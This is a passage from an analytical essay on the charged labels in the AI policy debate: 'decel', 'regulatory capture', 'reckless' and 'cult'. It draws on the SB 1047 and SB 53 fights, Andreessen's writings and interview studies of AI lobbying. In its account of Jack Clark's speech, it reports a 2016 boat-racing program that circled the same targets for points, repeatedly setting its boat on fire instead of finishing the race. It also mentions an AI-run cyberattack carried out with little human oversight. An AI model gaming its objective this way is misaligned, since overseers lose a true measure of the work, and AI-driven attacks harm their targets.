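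Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that removed Altman, made a similar reply in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025). She found the charge of being anti-technology "totally out of step" with the people she knew in AI safety, who were early adopters and enthusiasts for the industrial revolution. They did not avoid risk in general, either. Many came from circles close to effective altruism, where people like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. Toner was describing her acquaintances rather than reporting a survey, but her description is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of progress.

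Someone who wants regulators to approve nuclear reactors, apartment blocks and new medicines sooner, but wants frontier AI slowed, is probably not a decel by Cambridge's definition, because their worry doesn't extend to other new technologies. By Smith's looser usage, they are a decel about AI and an accelerationist about the rest. The Texas Republicans whom Smith criticised for trying to subsidise fossil-fuel plants against cheap solar power could be decels about energy and keen on AI. Smith observed that every field of technology seems to have a substantial number of American opponents. If people apply the word to one technology at a time, many Americans are decels about something, and the word no longer implies the general hostility to progress that makes it an insult.

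Accelerationists can reasonably reply that AI may speed up research in every other field, so a person who slows AI also slows medicine and energy, however much they like both. Amodei accepts the premise, since he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Slowing AI could therefore delay very large benefits, and people who propose it should say so. But they can still want those benefits, just as a patient who postpones an operation until the surgeon is ready still wants to get well.

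The term is harder to apply to heads of AI companies. If wanting frontier AI to develop more slowly is enough to make someone a decel, the word now covers several of the people who have done most to speed it up. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that progress would still seem fast. He expects serious problems and wants a deliberate slowdown, so he meets most of Cambridge's definition. Yet in a critical reply, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time, and reported that Altman and Musk had responded favourably to the proposal. In July 2026, Stan (2026) had already reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary.

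The label "decel" might also cover some accelerationists. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) summed up the case for a slower pace as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A person can want slower development this year because they expect it to lead to more progress over ten years.

### Speed and control

Toner thought critics of AI safety had a real complaint but had named it wrongly. She borrowed a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies* between dynamism, which means constant experiment and competition, and stasis, which values stability and central control. She thought some AI safety proposals plainly favoured stasis, such as the 2023 push to make companies obtain a licence before training the most advanced models. So did the long-unquestioned assumption that having fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one, would be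 safer. The example she liked least was a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which argued that protecting civilisation from some possible inventions would require constant worldwide surveillance.

Postrel's distinction separates deceleration from the pursuit of control, which Beff Jezos had called the same goal. "Decel" is a poor name for support for a single government project that races to build superintelligence, which would be highly centralised but not slow. It is also a poor name for Toner's positions. She supports transparency rules and outside audits, which might delay a company slightly while giving more people the means to criticise it, and she favours defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which means speeding up technologies that protect against other technologies.

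Toner did not think this complaint ruled out the danger. An AI takeover would also end human experimentation and competition, so people who value dynamism have their own reasons to worry about it.

### The "decel president"

In 2025, 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* turned the word "decel" against the accelerationists' own side, mocking effective accelerationists for having shot off their own toes one by one. The article complained that Donald Trump had imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies and had set off a brain drain, according to the one-line summary in Techmeme's *In backing Trump, effective accelerationists like Musk and Andreessen got a "Decel-in-Chief"*.

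Some of the people it mocked were already unhappy. According to reporting quoted in emptywheel's *And then the Russian Apologists Left, Complaining about TDS*, the tariffs had split Trump's supporters in the technology industry. The investor Balaji Srinivasan was a leading critic, and others joked on X that they would put pronouns back in their bios if share prices returned to their 2024 level.

Trump is not a decel in Cambridge's sense, because nothing suggests he thought technology was moving too fast. He did much of what accelerationists had asked for on AI rules, starting on his first day back in office, when he repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Tech Policy Press described the same administration as running on accelerationism. The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can remove rules for AI companies while making their equipment more expensive and driving researchers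 abroad.

404 Media's joke depends on "decel" describing the effects of someone's actions rather than their wishes, and Smith and Gulf Times had already used the word that way. This broad meaning let accelerationists apply the insult to people who denied wanting to slow anything. It also let a journalist apply it to a president whom prominent accelerationists had backed. TechCrunch counted Musk among the decels in 2023, and less than two years later Techmeme's summary named him as one of the accelerationists whom a decel had let down.

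## "Regulatory capture": the argument behind the charge

Accelerationists use the charge of regulatory capture to explain why several of the companies building advanced AI have asked governments to regulate it. According to the charge, the accused want AI so much that they ask the government to keep competitors away from it. This is almost the opposite of the motive attributed to a "decel", who supposedly wants less technology.

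### What capture means

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in 1971, arguing that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and that it works mainly for their benefit. This can happen even when officials are not corrupt. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that a rule change may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a handful of companies, which will pay lobbyists to get it, while any one citizen has too little at stake to take part.

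In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) adds that few officials understand machine learning and that those who do seldom know how companies deploy it, so legislators ask the companies. The companies then recommend their own practices as the standard, and rivals with less money or a different design struggle to comply. Dickinson, a law professor, wants courts to handle AI under existing law and so has a reason to stress the dangers of new statutes. Still, the mechanism is plausible whether or not one accepts that proposal.

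Thomas Metcalf's 2025 paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, which Dickinson cites, gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These features explain why companies have influence, but not what they will use it for. A firm that knows more than its regulator could argue for a licence that only it can obtain, or persuade the regulator to do nothing.

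Companies can also weaken a regulation and still benefit from the burden it puts on smaller rivals. California passed a consumer privacy law in 2018 because a wealthy property developer was threatening to put a stricter one to the voters. According to Dickinson, legislators hurried the bill through and relied partly on wording from lobbyists, who softened it. The law was weaker than the one voters might have chosen, but it still gave large firms an advantage because they could bear the costs it imposed more easily than small firms could.

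Most people who talk about regulatory capture in AI mean only that incumbents support strict rules to shut out newcomers. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition from recent social science, in which capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy outcome that harms the public interest. Lobbying to weaken or prevent a rule can therefore count as capture. Harmful rules that no company sought do not count, nor does company influence that leads to good rules.

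### Lying and being used

People who accuse safety advocates of regulatory capture may mean that the advocates lie about the risk to win rules that block their rivals, or that the advocates are sincere but are used by firms that would gain from such rules. To establish the first, a critic has to show that the advocates don't believe their own warnings. The second requires showing only that the warnings help to pass a rule and that the rule helps large firms. Sincere advocates can answer the first accusation by pointing to what they have given up, but that doesn't answer the second, because firms can also use sincere warnings.

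*Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) popularised the accusation that one's opponents in the AI debate are being used. The essay appeared on 6 June, a week after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*).

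Andreessen borrowed the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. When an American state restricts the sale of alcohol, Baptists support the law because they think drink is wicked, and bootleggers profit because the law closes the legal shops. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who will make more money if regulation protects a few government-approved companies from start-ups and open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). He argued that the bootleggers tend to win because they are less naive than the Baptists.

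His main evidence was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The example shows that a reform can miss its aim, but not that the law made the banks grow, since they might have grown as much or more without it.

Andreessen blurred the two accusations. A few lines after calling the Baptists sincere, he wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI "is probably a Bootlegger", and later that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". He explained the warnings of people who build AI as a way of boasting about the importance of their work. If being paid makes someone a Bootlegger, almost nobody qualifies as a Baptist, because most people who study a subject for long are paid by someone. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs observed that Andreessen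 never applied the same suspicion to himself, although he grows richer the more AI succeeds.

Andreessen did say that impugning motives was not enough, and he also argued that software has no goals and that predictions of extinction can't be tested. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from Point Nine, another venture capital firm, criticised him for psychoanalysing his opponents and making only one short, doubtful claim about the danger itself. The reply overlooks his point about testing, but it is roughly right about how much more he wrote about his opponents than about the danger.

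The comparison remained in use after the essay. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, also casts safety advocates as the Baptists in its account of AI policy. The accusation is fairly polite because it grants that the advocates are honest, which also makes it hard to dispel.

### The quarrel of October 2023

In late October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, some of the best-known AI scientists argued publicly over regulatory capture. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that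 Ng did not name names. An earlier Business Insider report on the same interview said the policy that worried him most was requiring a licence to develop AI.

Geoffrey Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which counted against the idea that the threat was a big-tech conspiracy. This is a strong defence against the accusation of lying, at least for Hinton himself. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered with the other accusation, that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models. Hinton's resignation doesn't answer this accusation, because LeCun, by writing "inadvertently", had already conceded that Hinton was sincere.

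LeCun was harsher about executives. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quoted him accusing Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying". He warned that if they succeeded, regulation would wipe out open-source AI and leave a few companies on the American West Coast and in China in control. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He named three kinds of risk: present harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and loss of control over very capable systems. He said governments should start work before the dangers were close. His answer gave reasons for regulation but did not address who would bear its costs. Neither man pointed to a particular bill in the reported exchange.

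Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, agreed with Ng and LeCun that large companies profit from talk of extinction, and called belief in the risk a "quasi-religious ideology". But while LeCun feared that the warnings would bring too much regulation, Whittaker feared that they would draw attention away from problems such as job losses and the use of copyrighted work without permission.

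LeCun also had an interest in the outcome, because Meta was among the largest companies releasing open models. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some capture accusations because they seem to serve the accuser, and cite statements by LeCun and Andreessen as examples. LeCun's sincerity is as hard to establish as Altman's.

### The argument, step by step

The accusation of lying has a clear structure, although the people who make it seldom spell it out:

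1. The leading laboratories warn that AI could cause human extinction.
2. The rules they ask for would burden small and open-source developers more than the laboratories themselves.
3. The laboratories know this.
4. So they give the warnings in order to get the rules.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have warned of extinction, but "Big Tech", the phrase critics often use, also includes much larger companies whose leaders mostly dismiss the idea. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the statement on extinction. Jeff Bezos of Amazon has called fear of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has perhaps gained more than any other from the AI boom, compared the technology to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk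 was the only serving head of a very large technology company who said outright that AI threatened human existence.

If talk of extinction helped technology companies in general, more of their leaders would presumably take part. But according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were doing harm with AI, so he met Musk in 2014 to ask him to tone down his warnings. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that only a few leading laboratories stand to gain from strict rules, so only they have a reason to warn. That would be a much smaller conspiracy than the one Hinton was mocking.

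Whether the rules would burden small and open-source developers depends on the rules. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Licences are the classic instrument of capture, since holders have an interest in keeping their number small. By July 2026 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had each published a detailed proposal for regulating the most capable models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the three proposals to existing bodies. Amodei wants an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis prefers a standards body like the one that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it and the federal government would oversee it. Altman proposes an international forum, like the one for nuclear energy, to certify companies and countries.

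All three proposals cover only a small class of very powerful models, so a start-up that builds an app or trains a modest system should escape most of the burden, but one that wants to compete at the frontier would not. As Axios points out, the three companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires. Hassabis's design looks the most exposed to capture, because the companies under review would pay for the reviewer. Wei and colleagues list industry influence over private standard-setters and auditors as one of the routes to capture.

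"Small" and "open-source" also describe different developers. Meta is open-source in this sense but is a large company, while many small firms build on free models instead of training large ones. A rule aimed only at expensive models could still hurt those firms if it led Meta to stop giving its models away.

Dickinson cites a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI called its rival DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open models, "state-controlled" and recommended that the US government ban DeepSeek's models. OpenAI was appealing to fear of China rather than fear of extinction. Companies evidently have other arguments for shutting out competitors, which makes talk of doom look less necessary to the supposed scheme.

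The argument's claim about what companies know is easy to accept. Companies with large policy teams understand who would find a rule expensive, and Anthropic's Jack Clark has publicly discussed thresholds to protect start-ups.

The conclusion is the weak part of the argument, because a company can know it will profit from a rule without having invented the reason for it. A drug company may know that compulsory trials keep out small competitors and still believe that untested drugs are dangerous. To show that profit motivates the AI laboratories' warnings, critics need evidence that the laboratories would not give them if they had nothing to gain.

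The timing of Sam Altman's warnings suggests that some AI leaders would warn of extinction even without a business to protect. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He has sounded more cheerful as OpenAI has gained products and revenue to protect. In late 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay about the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Someone using fear to protect a business would probably talk more about the danger as the business grew.

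Critics can see self-interest in the same record. OpenAI began as a safety project, and concern about extinction helped it attract money and staff. Altman might have stressed the danger while that was useful and stopped once investors and regulators became the more important audience. This explanation fits the evidence about Altman about as well as sincerity does. It fits Hinton and Bengio badly, because Hinton gave up a position at Google and Bengio has stayed outside the large companies.

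### SB 1047 as a test

California's Senate Bill 1047 was a better test of the charge than public statements, because companies had to take a position on a specific bill. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the support of safety advocates. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, along with expensive modifications of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and the state could have sued them if their carelessness caused a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models.

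| Company | What its leader has said about extinction risk | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement and later played the risk down | Opposed |
| Google | Demis Hassabis, head of its DeepMind laboratory, signed the statement | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed the statement | Judged, after amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
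| xAI | Elon Musk has given warnings for over a decade | Musk supported it |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016 | Opposed |

If the laboratories warned of catastrophe in order to get safety rules, the four that had given warnings should have welcomed this bill. Two did, one of them hesitantly. The other two fought it, as did Meta and Andreessen's firm. The cost threshold would have exempted nearly every start-up but covered the companies in the table.

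OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is less damaging to a more careful version of the regulatory capture charge. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. A company might well want a federal licence that it helps to design and still dislike a state law that exposes it to lawsuits. The opposition shows that OpenAI did not want just any safety rule, but it is weak evidence of which rules the company would choose for itself.

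SB 1047 also fits poorly with Andreessen's picture of Baptists and bootleggers, in which both groups back the same law and the bootleggers profit. The supposed Baptists promoted the bill, but most of the supposed bootleggers tried to defeat it. LeCun's worry about open models is harder to dismiss. A company that publishes a model can't recall the copies, and the sponsors narrowed the shutdown requirement partly for that reason. Meta would still have had to consider what strangers might do with its models before releasing them. Because the bill never took effect, it is unknown whether that would have ended free releases or just made them more careful.

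### Sacks against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

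Sacks was responding to a speech that Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published the day before. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, we turn on the light and find real creatures, while some people spend a great deal of money to persuade us that they are only clothes. He described Anthropic's latest model as showing more signs of recognising its own situation. He also recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle through the same targets, repeatedly setting its boat on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race.

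The speech is frightening, as Clark intended, but its policy content is mild by comparison. Clark proposed nothing that would shut out competitors, such as a licence or a restriction on open models. He urged the public to force AI companies to publish data about jobs, to monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and to disclose what they know about systems that pursue the wrong goals. He also told an audience of specialists to spend less time persuading people and more time listening to labour groups and religious leaders.

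The better evidence for Sacks's charge was Anthropic's support for Senate Bill 53, the California successor to SB 1047, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. The law requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information and protects employees who report dangers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back the bill in public, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could accept the law. Clark called the accusation "perplexing". He said that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported a state law only because Congress was slow. He added that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. Amodei issued his own statement a week later.

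SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is hard to see how the law directly damages start-ups. The claim that Anthropic was principally responsible for state regulation is even weaker. Dickinson notes that American legislators introduced about 1,000 AI bills in the first four months of 2025. The state laws he lists deal with faked videos, manipulative web design, biased hiring software and similar subjects, which concerned legislators without Anthropic's prompting.

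Sacks could still be right about motive. A company that already publishes safety reports loses little from a law that makes others do the same, and it may gain customers by looking responsible. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies might want the law to copy their existing practices so that competitors would have to match them. Anthropic could gain this modest commercial advantage without inventing any dangers.

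LeCun repeated the charge a few weeks later. Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack in which AI did most of the work with very little human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models.

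The first restrictions that followed from such fears fell on the companies that had voiced them. Axios reported that in the summer of 2026, worries about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to restrict or delay access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These restrictions don't rule out a capture strategy, since such a strategy can backfire. But a company that expected fear to protect its business might have reconsidered after them, and within weeks Anthropic and OpenAI were both on record asking for more regulation.

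### Capture by preventing rules

Safety advocates have responded with their own charge of regulatory capture. They argue that companies capture policy mainly by stopping governments from making rules, and that a firm does this when it praises regulation in general but lobbies against each actual bill. Their favourite example is SB 1047.

The wider history of capture gives them some support. Third Bit's textbook case is the Minerals Management Service, the US agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling. Its staff rubber-stamped inspection reports, and the Obama administration eventually abolished it. The oil companies there benefited from rules going unenforced, rather than from strict rules that kept out competitors.

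The most direct evidence about AI comes from 17 interviews with policy experts that Wei and colleagues conducted in January and February 2024. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what AI regulation should achieve, what industry wanted from it, and how companies tried to get it. Two of the interviews were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and the rest with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations in the United States and Europe. The interviewees spoke anonymously.

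Most of them feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet had enough commercial success to be worth protecting. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model might cost a billion dollars. The first reason was more convincing in early 2024 than it is now.

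In 15 of the study's 17 interviews, experts mentioned that companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers talk about. Their examples included the claims that regulation would mean losing a race with China and that safety and innovation are opposed, both common accelerationist arguments. Thirteen interviews mentioned direct lobbying. Several experts described executives who dismissed outside specialists as out of date and said that only "builders" understood the technology well enough to know that it was safe.

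Wei and colleagues contacted nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI, so their sample leaves out some of the people most likely to disagree. They also recruited partly through acquaintances. People at think tanks and advocacy groups who follow AI policy may be more worried about weak rules than start-up founders. The interviews also predate the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, and took place well before the three laboratories' 2026 proposals. They are good evidence of what policy specialists feared in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies wanted.

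Lobbying records are consistent with the interviews, although they don't show what companies lobbied for. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of people lobbying on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023 and that industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of them. Trade associations generally opposed any rules for general-purpose AI, and many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private. Andreessen's firm announced in 2023 that it would fund political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. According to one of the experts, some elected officials took this as a warning against regulating AI at all.

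Small developers lobby too. Two interviewees independently brought up Mistral, a French start-up known for open models. Cédric O, a co-founder and former senior official with a reputation for criticising the technology industry, lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral, the kind of firm that Andreessen and LeCun wanted to protect from capture, was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

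Critics who focus on AI's present-day harms make a similar case against the industry. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies AI accountability, identified 27 patterns by which companies get public bodies to serve their interests. It then found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. The count depends on how broadly one defines a pattern and on what journalists chose to report, so it is better evidence of the variety of methods than of how often they work.

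AI companies may not be the only ones trying to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central regulator would also attract lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies whose work AI threatens, and who might prefer rules that keep it out of their professions. In the forum discussion *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a commenter complained that a journalist had treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropic funding for AI safety as strange and possibly sinister. Both are attempts to influence the government, though the philanthropic funders have no shareholders.

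Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that American AI policy had been captured yet. Capture is difficult to judge because people disagree about what the public interest requires, and the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. People who disagree about the risk from AI will usually disagree about capture too. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will see the veto of SB 1047 as a victory for companies over the public, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see it as the rejection of a bad law. Similarly, a licensing requirement would leave the market with fewer competitors, but it would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition if it prevented a catastrophe.

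## "Reckless" and "cult": charges against accelerationists, and the cult charge returned

Safety advocates accuse the people racing to build advanced AI of recklessness, and critics from several camps have called e/acc a cult. Accelerationists have made both charges against their critics in return.

A reckless person sees a grave risk to others and takes it without an adequate reason. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation isn't reckless if she has a good reason to take the risk. A driver who fails to notice a red light is negligent rather than reckless, because he never saw the danger. Anyone who calls a person reckless therefore has to show that the person knew of the risk and that their reasons for taking it were too weak.

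### The pause letter and after

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, accused AI laboratories of recklessness without using the word. It described them as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. As evidence that the laboratories knew of the danger, the signatories quoted OpenAI, which had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems. They replied, "That point is now," and OpenAI could hardly deny a concern it had raised itself.

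The signatories also set a high standard for an adequate reason. They wanted developers to follow independently audited rules that would make powerful systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard prosecutors have to meet in a criminal trial, and developers would have to meet it in advance, which few past technologies could have done. The letter's precedents for a pause don't settle whether that standard is reasonable. They include human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous, but also eugenics, which people came to reject as wrong, not as insufficiently tested.

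The letter was addressed to laboratories and did not mention e/acc, then a small online movement that trained no large models. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". This explanation makes them sound less reckless, since a company that would stop if its rivals did has at least some reason to continue. It also fits the letter's fallback demand that governments impose a moratorium if the companies could not quickly agree on a pause.

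By September 2025 the institute was asking for more. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement, compared with about 32,000 for the 2023 letter.

Journalists have also applied the word "reckless" to e/acc. In December 2023 Business Insider, in a passage that Language Log reprinted, placed the movement on a "razor's edge" between techno-libertarian philosophy and a "nihilistic, even reckless" approach to AI. The word was already familiar in Silicon Valley. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) recalled a decade in which people had blamed the technology industry for inequality, misinformation and reckless "disruption". That older complaint was about damage already done, whereas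 safety advocates accuse companies of risking a future disaster.

### Can someone who sees no danger be reckless?

If Marc Andreessen sincerely puts his p(doom) at zero, he is not reckless about extinction in the strict sense, because he does not think he is taking that risk. He could still be negligent, but a critic would have to show that the evidence of danger is strong enough that he should have noticed it.

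One reader of the e/acc founders' 2022 essay compared their plan to taping humanity's foot to the accelerator and putting on a blindfold. Someone who chooses not to learn about a danger, as the blindfold implies, can't plead ignorance of it. But the comparison doesn't fit people who have considered the arguments and disagree, only those who refuse to consider them.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, declined to give a p(doom) in a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He argued that there are far too many possible futures to survey, that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening ones, and that small uncertainties in a chaotic system soon become large. He also said that when he asks doomers how disaster would come about, the chain of events they describe often includes a step that is physically impossible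 or very unlikely.

But if the danger can't be estimated, nobody can know that it is small. Verdon is also less sceptical about his own forecast that the laws of physics make a larger and grander civilisation more likely. Someone who says the odds of disaster are unknowable and continues anyway is closer to recklessness than someone who sincerely thinks they are zero.

The charge of recklessness best fits the heads of the leading laboratories, who are among those accelerationists call doomers. They signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they knew of the risk, and the dispute is about their reasons for building the technology despite it. A common defence is that less careful people would build it anyway. That is a good reason only if a company's participation makes the outcome safer, and in a race every company can use the others as its excuse.

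### "A form of murder"

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argued that caution is the dangerous choice. He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, so any slowdown would lead to deaths, which he called "a form of murder".

This reply has the same structure as the charge of recklessness. By this argument, people who delay AI knowingly accept continued deaths from disease and accidents to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has observed, and they are the reckless ones if that reason is inadequate.

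Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He considers the result "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". Nobody can name the people who would have lived if a nuclear plant had replaced a coal-fired one, so officials who block a useful technology seldom get the blame they would get for approving a harmful one.

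The manifesto also contains an answer to the suspicion that developers risk other people's lives for their own profit. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value. If so, other people would bear nearly all the losses from a delay. Verdon told Fridman that AI would let civilisation support many more humans, and that we have a responsibility to these future people. An accelerationist could also argue that powerful AI would help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, in which case delay might raise the risk of extinction. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, a critical account of the movement published in *Science* in 2025, describes accelerationists in its abstract as regarding stagnation as a greater danger than uncontrolled advance.

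Fortune (2023) replied by asking about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone seriously wanted to slow its use in science and medicine. 404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman. The pause letter partly supports both outlets, since its signatories denied wanting "a pause on AI development in general" and looked forward to a long "AI summer" of benefits. But as with the replies to "decel", slowing the most capable models could also slow medicine. Fortune also granted that a few people see AI as wholly negative, citing Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who sees no positive use for generative AI.

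"Murder" is the weakest part of Andreessen's case, because murder normally requires an intention to kill and people who want a pause don't want anyone to die. "Reckless" would have been a stronger charge. His nuclear example is also flawed, since he writes that America can build the missing plants "anytime we decide we want to". A society can't reverse extinction, but it can reverse excessive caution, though too late for those who died in the meantime.

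The two documents also make nearly the same complaint about who decides. The letter's signatories objected to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders". Andreessen objected to experts he calls "unelected, and unaccountable" and accuses of playing God with everyone else's lives. Each side accuses the other of imposing a risk without consent, but the public has not agreed to the risk that either side prefers.

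Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticised e/acc for reducing the options to "accelerate or die". Fridman asked Verdon about a middle ground between a complete halt and "all systems go". Verdon replied that the market would supply the caution, since people don't put money into things that harm them, and that customers would create demand for outside auditors. This argument works well for a product that injures its buyers, but less well for one that helps each buyer while adding slightly to a shared danger.

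### E/acc as a cult

In November 2023 The Information, a technology news site, headlined its report on e/acc "It's a cult". The next month, Baker-White (2023), in *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*, noted that Andreessen had called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism" and that Garry Tan called him "brother". Beff Jezos had at various times described e/acc on Twitter as "a meta-religion", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult".

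Accelerationists supplied much of the religious language themselves. In their founding essay, Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote that e/acc is about "having faith" in the process by which civilisation adapts. Andreessen announces "the good news" in his manifesto and begins dozens of sentences with "We believe". The Genetic Literacy Project thought it closer to a catechism than a manifesto. The manifesto ends with a list of patron saints for readers to study "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". The list includes John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, so Andreessen presumably did not mean it entirely seriously.

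Verdon doesn't seem entirely serious either. When Fridman asked whether e/acc was to some degree a cult, he answered, "Define cult?" He said its supporters talk about thermodynamics as "our god" and sometimes do "cult-like things", but have no ceremonies or robes. When Fridman added, "Not yet," Verdon agreed. He described the style as "meta-irony", which leaves outsiders unsure whether the speaker is joking. This helps deflect criticism, because a critic who quotes the jokes looks humourless and a supporter can disown any of them. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on an effective altruist forum, one participant thought the whole movement was ironic, and another replied that most members were in earnest.

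Religious language is common in technology. Epstein, who trained as secular humanist clergy, describes digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation across the industry in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. But Epstein compares the industry to a religion, and most religions are not cults.

### "Successionist" and "pro-extinction"

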